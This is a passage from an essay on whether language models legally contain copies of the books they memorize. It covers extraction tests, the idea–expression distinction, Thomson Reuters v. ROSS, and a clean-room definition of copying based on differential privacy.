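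Video games fall somewhere in between. In *No Man's Sky*, the program generates each planet when a player arrives, using a fixed set of materials and some randomness. Lemley and Cooper think a court would say that the planets nobody has visited aren't in the game yet. A model that writes an original story is similar. The question is whether a model that recites a novel is retrieving something or generating it afresh, and they would expect different answers for different books:

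| How the text comes out | Example | Is there a copy in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably, from a short prompt | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
| Reliably, but only with a search for the most likely continuation | Some passages with a probability of about 0.1% | Probably |
| Only after hundreds or thousands of random attempts | More weakly memorized works | Hard to say |
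| Not at all, as far as anyone can tell | *Sandman Slim* in the same model | No |

The continuation in the second row can be the most likely one even with a probability of only 0.1%, because a model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible 50-token continuations. If it is, a program that searches for the most likely continuation will find it every time, while random sampling will produce it about once in a thousand attempts. The same weights can therefore seem to store a passage reliably or hardly at all, depending on software that isn't part of the weights.

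For the third group, Lemley and Cooper compare the model to an enormous decision tree in which one branch happens to spell out the book. If the model produces the passage once in 1,000 attempts, it seems strange to say that the model contained the passage when it didn't contain the other 999 outputs.

Comparing the model to Word, which can also produce the passage if a user types it, makes the memorized output look more accidental than it is. Suppose one of the model's 1,000 outputs reproduces a 50-token passage from a book, and the other 999 match no particular book. A user needs about 10 bits of information to pick the right output, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. If a model that had never seen the book would give each token a probability of 50%, picking out the passage would take 50 bits. In this example, the trained model's weights supply the other 40 bits, and they do so only because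 the book was in the training data. Whether 40 bits out of 50 is enough for a copy is a legal judgement, but the model contains information about the passage that Word does not.

The result of a functional test can also change over time, even if the weights stay the same. Extraction methods keep improving, and Lemley and Cooper think that later ones will probably recover more text. A model could therefore contain no provable copy of a novel in 2026 and an obvious one in 2028. They also cite a 2026 study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in which training models further on some books made them reproduce other books from their earlier training. This is strong evidence that the original weights held those other books. But the further-trained model has different weights from the one the company released, so a court would have to decide whether this still counts as getting the work out of the original.

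### The file without a key

Haviv and colleagues accept that extraction proves a model has information about a text, but deny that this makes the model a copy. They argue that a PDF or an MP3 counts as a copy because ordinary software can open it and reproduce the work exactly. An encrypted file without a key, one of their examples, arguably fails that test, however much information it contains. Similarly, showing that an expert could recover a deleted file from a hard drive doesn't show that the drive still stores the file in the ordinary sense.

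They think that extraction resembles the expert's recovery more than it resembles opening a PDF. It is an unreliable procedure that depends on prior knowledge and deliberate effort. Researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting models with other passages of *The Great Gatsby*, and Getty had to imitate its own captions. Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's part in this. They quote an American appeals court that required "something more" than "mere ownership of a machine used by others to make illegal copies". (The legal scholar Oren Bracha objects for another reason, that physical copying inside a model falls outside the expression that copyright protects.)

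Their other comparison is with brain scans. Scientists can partly reconstruct a picture from the brain activity of a person looking at it, but nobody would say the brain contains a copy of the picture. Lemley and Cooper convincingly answer that the brain studies use a separate system, trained on natural images, to fill in what the scan leaves out. No second system supplies the missing words when a language model recites a book. The prompt could in principle supply them, but the controls in the book studies rule that out.

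The encrypted file is a better comparison, and it addresses a requirement that the argument about Monday and Tuesday leaves out. Under Section 101, people must be able to perceive or reproduce the work, so information that nobody can get at shouldn't be enough. But the comparison doesn't fit every memorized book. An encryption key is usually a long secret number, while the "key" to *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B is the start of the novel's first sentence, which is publicly available. The comparison fits *Beloved* better, since researchers had to supply long stretches of the novel to reveal most of the text, and someone who already has that much of the book has little need for the model.

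The comparison to a locked file may fit best after a company has tried to make a model forget. The NeMo edit to Stable Diffusion seemed to remove most of the memorized images, until Kowalczuk and colleagues found inputs that made the model produce them again. Until then, the edited model was much like a locked file. Haviv and colleagues' argument would favour the company in that period, while Cooper and Grimmelmann would say the images had been in the model all along.

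### Does it matter where the text is?

None of these tests depends on where in the network the text is stored. Suppose one model keeps a page of a novel in a few reserved neurons, as MemSinks was designed to do, and another spreads the same page over every layer. If both recite the page equally easily, the Munich court, the Copyright Office and all the scholars discussed here would have to treat them alike. Lemley and Cooper say that current methods can't identify which weights encode a memorized work, but they don't consider this an obstacle to finding a copy. A file on an ordinary computer's disk may also be stored in scattered pieces.

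How the model holds the text could matter in principle. Lemley and Cooper write that if a model calls on a stored version of the work, the requirement of fixation is clearly met, but if it generates the text on the fly, the user creates the copy by prompting it. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that real recitation is probably a mixture of the two. A judge who took the distinction literally would need to know how much of each occurred inside the network.

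Lemley and Cooper don't expect courts to go that far. They think that if a model has stored instructions that reliably reproduce a novel, a court would probably find this close enough to storing the novel. An expert can measure this reliability from the model's output and probabilities, without locating any neurons.

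## Does the line between idea and expression match any line inside the network?

Interpretability researchers mostly sort what a model has learned by whether it survives a change of wording, but judges use other criteria to decide what copyright protects. Even if an expert shows that a model can reliably reproduce a page of a book, a court still has to decide whether copyright protects what is on the page. The court may also have to consider material that the model reproduces in different words, because copyright in a novel can cover the plot and characters as well as the sentences.

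### How courts separate ideas from expression

The classic American case, *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), was about two love stories. In Anne Nichols's play *Abie's Irish Rose*, a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman, their fathers quarrel, and the grandchildren bring the families together. Universal later made a film with much the same outline. Judge Learned Hand explained that anyone can describe a play more and more generally by leaving out more of its incidents, until the description contains only ideas, which nobody owns. He found that the film had taken only ideas. He also wrote that nobody had ever been able to fix the boundary between idea and expression, and nobody ever could.

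Here is the first *Harry Potter* novel at five levels:

1. Rowling's own sentences.
2. A summary of every scene in new words, with all the characters' names.
3. A boy with a scar lives in a cupboard at his aunt and uncle's house. He learns on his eleventh birthday that he is a wizard, goes to a boarding school in a castle, and stops his parents' killer from getting a magic stone.
4. An orphan discovers that he belongs to a hidden world of magic and defeats his parents' killer.
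5. Good defeats evil.

Copyright protects Rowling's sentences but not the idea that good defeats evil. A court would probably protect the full summary and treat the orphan's story as an idea. Judges could easily disagree about the version with the cupboard and the castle.

Courts had to be more systematic with computer programs. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court described a program at several levels, from the code up to its general purpose. At each level, it removed whatever copyright doesn't protect, which is called filtration. It then compared only the rest with the defendant's program.

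Courts filter out facts, ideas and anything the author took from older works. They also filter out wording that has "merged" with an idea, which happens when the idea can be expressed in so few ways that owning the words would mean owning the idea. In a 1967 case, a court refused to protect a contest rule that instructed people to write their name, address and Social Security number on a box top or a piece of paper. Courts exclude stock elements too, such as the detective who gathers all the suspects in one room, as well as names, titles and slogans, which the US Copyright Office considers too short to protect.

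Filtration can separate protected from unprotected material within a single passage. In an example from Cooper and Grimmelmann, GPT-4 reproduced part of a *New York Times* investigation of the city's taxi trade almost word for word. Filtration would remove the fact that more than 950 drivers had filed for bankruptcy. It would probably also remove a former official's remark that nobody wanted to "kill the golden goose", since the reporter didn't write it and it is a common saying. The reporter's own phrases would remain, such as "a financial trap for thousands of immigrant drivers", along with the choice and order of details. The model reproduced all of this in one continuous stretch, and a test for verbatim memorization would treat it as a single passage.

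The amount left after filtration determines whether protection is thin, as for a news article, or thick, as for a novel. Haviv and colleagues explain that an ordinary product photograph of a bottle also gets thin protection, so another photographer can take a similar picture of the same bottle.

Whether copyright law treats a story's events as idea or expression can depend on whether the author presents them as true. In *Nash v. CBS* (1990), a writer sued over a television show that used his theory that the gangster John Dillinger survived his reported death. He lost because anyone may use a historical theory, even a disputed one. He would have had a better case if he had published the same events as a novel. A model could represent Dillinger's survival in much the same way whether the training text was a history or a novel.

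### Four cases

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases:

| | Copyright protects it | Copyright doesn't protect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact wording** | The lyrics of a recent song | A standard licence notice, an old poem |
| **Content that survives rewording** | A detailed plot, a developed character | A theme |

The lyrics of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", from the Munich case against OpenAI, are protected wording, since Grönemeyer could have written them in many other ways. A theme such as love between the children of feuding families is an unprotected idea that anyone may use and a model can express in any language. In both cases, the legal category matches what an interpretability researcher would expect.

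Wording that a model memorizes is not always protected by copyright. The model has to store the exact words of a Shakespeare sonnet, just as it does for "Männer", but the sonnet is out of copyright because Shakespeare died in 1616. A short licence notice is unprotected for a different reason, which is that its wording is standard and functional. Some longer licences may be protected, and the GNU General Public License, which covers a lot of free software, has a copyright notice of its own. These cases matter in practice because licences and religious texts make up much of what the Pythia models recite.

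The two lines also differ for Harry Potter, who is a concept in the researchers' sense but whom copyright protects as a developed character.

Suppose a tool could perfectly separate exact wording from everything else, and a court treated the wording as expression and the rest as ideas. The court would classify the lyrics and the theme correctly, but it would wrongly treat the sonnet as protected and Harry as free for anyone to use. Ranking the weights by how many texts share them wouldn't help, because Harry and the licence notice both appear in many texts.

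The mistake about the sonnet is fairly easy to correct, because an expert can look up when the author died and remove old works from the results. The mistake about Harry is much harder to correct, because there is no list of which characters are developed enough, and which plots are detailed enough, for copyright to protect them.

### Copying a story without its words

Non-literal copying means taking protected expression, such as a detailed plot or a developed character, without taking the words. CopyBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests language models for both literal and non-literal copying. According to Haviv and colleagues, it shows that models can write continuations that keep a novel's characters, relationships and fictional world even when they reuse none of its wording.

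This is a problem for methods that target only wording. GPT-4.1's version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* followed Martin's scene but counted as no extraction. Researchers would consider it a success if a model forgot a book's wording but could still answer questions about its content, as partly happened in Jha and colleagues' unlearning experiment. Martin's lawyers might reply that the remaining knowledge includes part of what he owns. Even the paraphrase of Nabokov that Llama 2 wrote without its token heads could infringe.

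A plot can still be protected by copyright if the model learned it from reviews or fan sites, since a detailed summary can contain the novelist's expression. Removing the novel from the training data might therefore not remove the protected material.

Non-literal copying is also harder to measure. A program can count matching words, but if it counts matching events, it will find many in any two school stories, most of them stock elements such as the first day, the unfair teacher and the big match. A useful count would have to filter out the stock elements first, which courts find difficult.

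Pictures of Super Mario raise the same problem in image models. Nobody owns the idea of a plumber in a video game, but Nintendo's Mario is recognisable in any pose or style. Haviv and colleagues used a Google image model to make several new pictures of him. As far as they know, none of these was in the training data, so a search for copied training images would find nothing. They also cite *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* (2024), which found that image models draw recognisable characters even from prompts that describe them only indirectly. The model has evidently learned what researchers call a concept, something stable about Mario that doesn't depend on any one picture, and copyright protects it.

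### Does training extract only ideas?

The legal scholar Oren Bracha argues that training extracts only information that copyright doesn't protect. On this view, a company may have to copy a novel to train a model, but the model learns features and patterns from it, such as how people build sentences and how stories usually develop. If that were true of every work, the weights would contain no expression.

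Cooper and Grimmelmann cite Bracha's work as an example of legal writing that describes a model's contents in terms like "features" and "patterns". They object that such terms make it seem unnecessary to examine what the model has encoded, which makes it easy to conclude that any expression in the output must come from the user's prompt. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who joked that *The New York Times* might as well sue a toothpick company, because you could read today's lead article by measuring exactly the right part of a toothpick and converting the number into English.

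The joke fails because the instructions for finding the right part of the toothpick would have to contain about as much information as the article. The *Times*'s prompts ranged from one sentence to several paragraphs, and GPT-4 added hundreds of words that weren't in them, so those words had to come from the model.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorization differs from other learning only in degree. Every useful model encodes features of its training data, and a memorized article is an unusually detailed feature. If they are right, calling something a pattern doesn't show that it is an idea. Hand made a very similar point about plays, that adding detail to a description gradually turns an idea into expression.

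Their reply disproves the claim that training *never* captures expression, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that training captures no expression from most works. Models seem to memorize only a few books at length, so Bracha's description could still be roughly right for the rest. Even if the text of those other books can't be extracted, though, the model may still contain their plots.

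Bracha also objects that copyright isn't concerned with physical copying inside a model, an argument that doesn't depend on how much models memorize. Haviv and colleagues cite other scholars who similarly argue that a purely technical reproduction doesn't use the work "as a work", because it communicates nothing to anyone.

This moves the disagreement from networks to law. If physical storage doesn't count, however complete, then finding every sentence of a novel in the weights wouldn't refute Bracha. But people who take this position can't also support it by saying that models contain only patterns, because that is false for some books. The argument also helps a company much less if its chatbot shows the text to readers, because the words then communicate what the author wrote.

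### The same weights under different laws

One way to test whether a network could contain the legal line between idea and expression is to keep the weights fixed and change something else. If the legal answer changes, it can't be determined by measuring how the weights store the text.

The date alone can change whether copyright protects a memorized text. *The Great Gatsby* was under copyright in the United States until the end of 2020. A model that could recite it then would have been reciting public-domain text the next day, with no change to its weights.

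The answer also depends on where someone copies the file. Copyright in Orwell's *1984*, another novel that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized, has expired in Britain but lasts until the end of 2044 in the United States.

Custom can remove copyright protection or add to it. Haviv and colleagues stress that courts filter out a work's unprotected elements based on circumstances at the time of the alleged infringement. Their example of weakening protection is *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court let Google reuse parts of the Java programming language that many programmers had come to rely on. However, the Court assumed that copyright could cover this code and ruled that Google's use was fair. Characters can gain protection as their authors develop them. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a court protected the Batmobile, Batman's car, as a character in its own right.

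A model may encode these facts. It can probably give 1925 as the publication date of *Gatsby*, and its training data includes enough detective stories for it to identify the standard scenes. But storing a book's publication date is different from storing its text, so finding the date in the weights wouldn't show that the model stores old books differently from new ones.

The objection is stronger for custom. Haviv and colleagues suggest using generative models to judge how original a work is, on the theory that something is generic if it appears in many works. A model trained on millions of books should be a decent guide to what is common in them, and probably a better one than a judge who has read a few hundred.

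But they also point out that popularity alone doesn't remove protection. The phrase "kill the golden goose" and the name Harry Potter may each appear thousands of times in a model's training data. People use the phrase without thinking of any particular author, while almost everyone who writes about Harry is referring to Rowling's character. To tell the two apart, we need to know how many authors arrived at something independently, which a count of appearances doesn't show. Researchers could perhaps work this out from training data with authors and dates attached, but recovering it from the weights would be much harder.

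### Headnotes and the opinions they summarise

In September 2026, the Third Circuit, an American appeals court, had to separate protected from unprotected text in an AI case. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The dispute concerned Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Its editors take judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and write short summaries of their points of law, called headnotes.

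ROSS wanted to build a competing search engine. It hired a company to write roughly 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled by how well they answered the question. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame their questions. ROSS then trained its system on the memos to find good answers. The system didn't generate text, so users saw only passages from the opinions.

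The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. It also held that ROSS's use of them wasn't fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

To establish copying, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had compared each memo question with both the headnote and the opinion. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes where the question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. Bibas checked them and found that for 2,243, no reasonable juror could doubt that the writers had copied the headnote. The opinion served as a control, since a question that matched both texts might have come from the opinion, which anyone may copy.

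In the same 2025 ruling, Bibas also reasoned that even a headnote quoting an opinion word for word could be protected. He compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing which parts of a block of marble to remove. If he is right, the same sentence can be free to copy from the opinion but protected in the headnote. A model that memorized the sentence would store the same tokens either way. The ABA Journal reported that Bibas had changed his mind since a 2023 opinion, so even one judge can draw the line differently in the same case.

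ROSS's supporters thought merger should have decided the case, but Bibas rejected that defence in his ruling, which FindLaw reproduces. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) argued that individual headnotes lack originality and that merger rules out protecting them. After the appeal, Dave Hansen argued in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the appeals court had got merger wrong too.

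The critics have a point, because Westlaw tells its editors to be accurate and brief and generally to follow the court's language, which leaves few ways to state a point of law. But merger is a weaker argument for the 2,243 headnotes than for headnotes in general. The memo questions resembled these headnotes and differed from the opinions, so the headnotes must also have differed from the opinions, and there were evidently at least two ways to make each point.

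None of this required anyone to examine the weights. ROSS's system may have learned only which passages answer which questions, which looks like the kind of unprotected information Bracha describes. ROSS still lost because its contractor had copied protected text to teach the system. So a company could still be liable for copying during training even if it proved that its network stores only ideas.

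The ruling may not apply to language models, since the court described ROSS's system as not generative. Copyright lawyers expect litigants in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. ROSS has also asked the full court to rehear the case (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

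### A definition with the ideas left blank

Computer scientists have also tried to define copying mathematically. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, asks when a company could promise careful users that its model won't make them infringe by accident. The "clean room" is a software engineering method in which one team writes down what a competitor's program does, and a second team, which has never seen the program, builds a new one from that description. The second team gets the ideas without the expression, so any similarity in the result is independent creation, which copyright allows.

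Cohen applies this to models by imagining two versions of the same situation. In the real one, a user works with a model trained on the whole dataset. In the clean room, the same user works with a model trained without a certain protected work $c$ or anything derived from it. If $\tau$ is the user's chance of copying in the real world and $\tau_{-c}$ is the chance in the clean room, a training method is safe when

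$$\tau_{-c} \le \beta \ \text{ for every protected work } c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau \le \kappa$$

In words, anyone who would almost never copy a work without access to it through the model must also be unlikely to copy it when using the real model. The numbers $\beta$ and $\kappa$ set how unlikely copying must be.

Cohen proves that one existing method, differential privacy, can meet this standard. It limits how much any single text can change a model, and a number $\varepsilon$ sets the limit. Leaving out small terms, the guarantee is $\kappa \approx e^{\varepsilon} N \beta$, where $N$ is the number of protected works behind the dataset. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and 200,000 works, $\kappa$ is about 30 million times $\beta$. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could keep $\beta$ to about one in a million or one in a billion. The guarantee limits the user's chance of copying to at most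 3% if $\beta$ is one in a billion, but it is empty if $\beta$ is one in a million, because the bound is then above 100%.

The method also requires that no protected work's expression appear in more than one item in the dataset. Cohen considers this requirement hopeless for training a large model from scratch, so the result is, as Cohen says, mostly of theoretical interest.

Although Cohen's definition is designed to keep a model from copying expression, it includes no method for finding expression inside the model. It takes as given a function called $\text{ideas}(w)$, which picks out the unprotected ideas in a work $w$, and another that lists every work substantially similar to $w$. Cohen never computes either and regards this as a strength, because the proofs then hold wherever a court draws the line. The definition also needs a list of works still under copyright and a record of which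 works derive from which. Lawyers or judges have to supply all of this.

Cohen uses the same functions to describe the worst kind of failure, a model that gives a user a protected work in return for nothing but its ideas. For example, someone might ask for rhyming advice about getting through life, loneliness and confusion, and receive the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

An earlier definition, near access-freeness, allows this. It requires a model to stay close to one that never saw the work. Its main algorithm trains two models on separate halves of the data, gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the first model has stored the Dr. Seuss book under its ideas and outputs it with certainty. The second has never seen the book and gives it a probability of $10^{-30}$. The lower value is $10^{-30}$ for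 the book and zero for everything else, so rescaling gives the book a probability of 1.

### Where the lines come close

The Dr. Seuss example also suggests the strongest argument for a partial match. If a user supplies only the ideas and gets the author's words back, the words must have come from the model. Cohen gives a short proof of a similar result, using two poems that express the same ideas in completely different words. If a model is fixed before anyone chooses one of the poems, it receives the same prompt either way, so it can't reliably produce the chosen poem. A training method that always leads to the chosen poem must therefore have taken its expression from the training data.

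Researchers could turn this into a measurement. They would give two models an outline of a work's ideas, one model trained on the work and one trained without it, and compare how well they predict the text:

$$\text{expression learned} = \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(\text{text} \mid \text{ideas})}{P_{\text{clean}}(\text{text} \mid \text{ideas})}$$

In a made-up example, a model that has never seen a novel gives each of 50 tokens from it a probability of 40%, even with a detailed outline. A model trained on the novel gives each one 95%. The score is the difference, about 62 bits. For the rule about writing your name on a box top, both models might give each token 95%, and the score would be zero.

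This score agrees well with copyright law. It is low when an idea leaves little choice of words, as in the merger doctrine, and when any writer would include the same stock details. It is high when the author had many options and the model learned which one the author chose. To measure non-literal copying, researchers could replace the probability of the exact text with the total probability of all texts that have the same detailed plot, though they would have to estimate that total from samples.

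The score doesn't distinguish an old poem from a new one, but adding a date would solve that. Deciding what the outline should include is a more serious problem. A telephone number is a fact, so nobody owns it, but a model that hasn't seen it can't predict the digits. The score is therefore zero if the outline includes the number, but otherwise it is high and the number looks like expression. With *Harry Potter*, someone has to decide whether the cupboard and the castle belong in the outline. Cohen leaves the function that would make this decision blank, and Hand thought nobody could fix the boundary it would have to draw.

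Still, the measurement could help a judge. Researchers could repeat it with outlines at different levels of detail, from "good defeats evil" to a summary of every scene, and report how much the model learned beyond what each outline contains. The judge would then decide, based on the law, at which level ideas end and expression begins.

The match is better for a different legal question, whether any copying occurred. Copyright doesn't stop two people from writing the same thing independently, so to prove copying, an author usually shows that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Nobody can find out what a human defendant would have written without reading the work, but researchers can train a second copy of a model with the work left out of its training data.

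The Stanford AI Lab found that Pythia could correctly continue a list of medical abbreviations before training had reached that list, which is about as close to independent creation as a model can get.

A company that copied the plaintiff's text isn't excused by showing that its model would have learned the same text from someone else's copy. Cohen cites this objection to near access-freeness from *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). A fair test would therefore have to remove the work's summaries, adaptations and quotations from the training data, along with the work itself.

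The same test would work for a plot. A model trained without *A Game of Thrones* might still write about knights in a frozen forest, since many fantasy novels have them. If only the model trained with the novel writes a scene where Ser Waymar meets pale figures among the trees, the scene came from Martin's book, directly or through a summary. A judge would still have to decide whether Martin's copyright covers a scene retold in that much detail but in different words.
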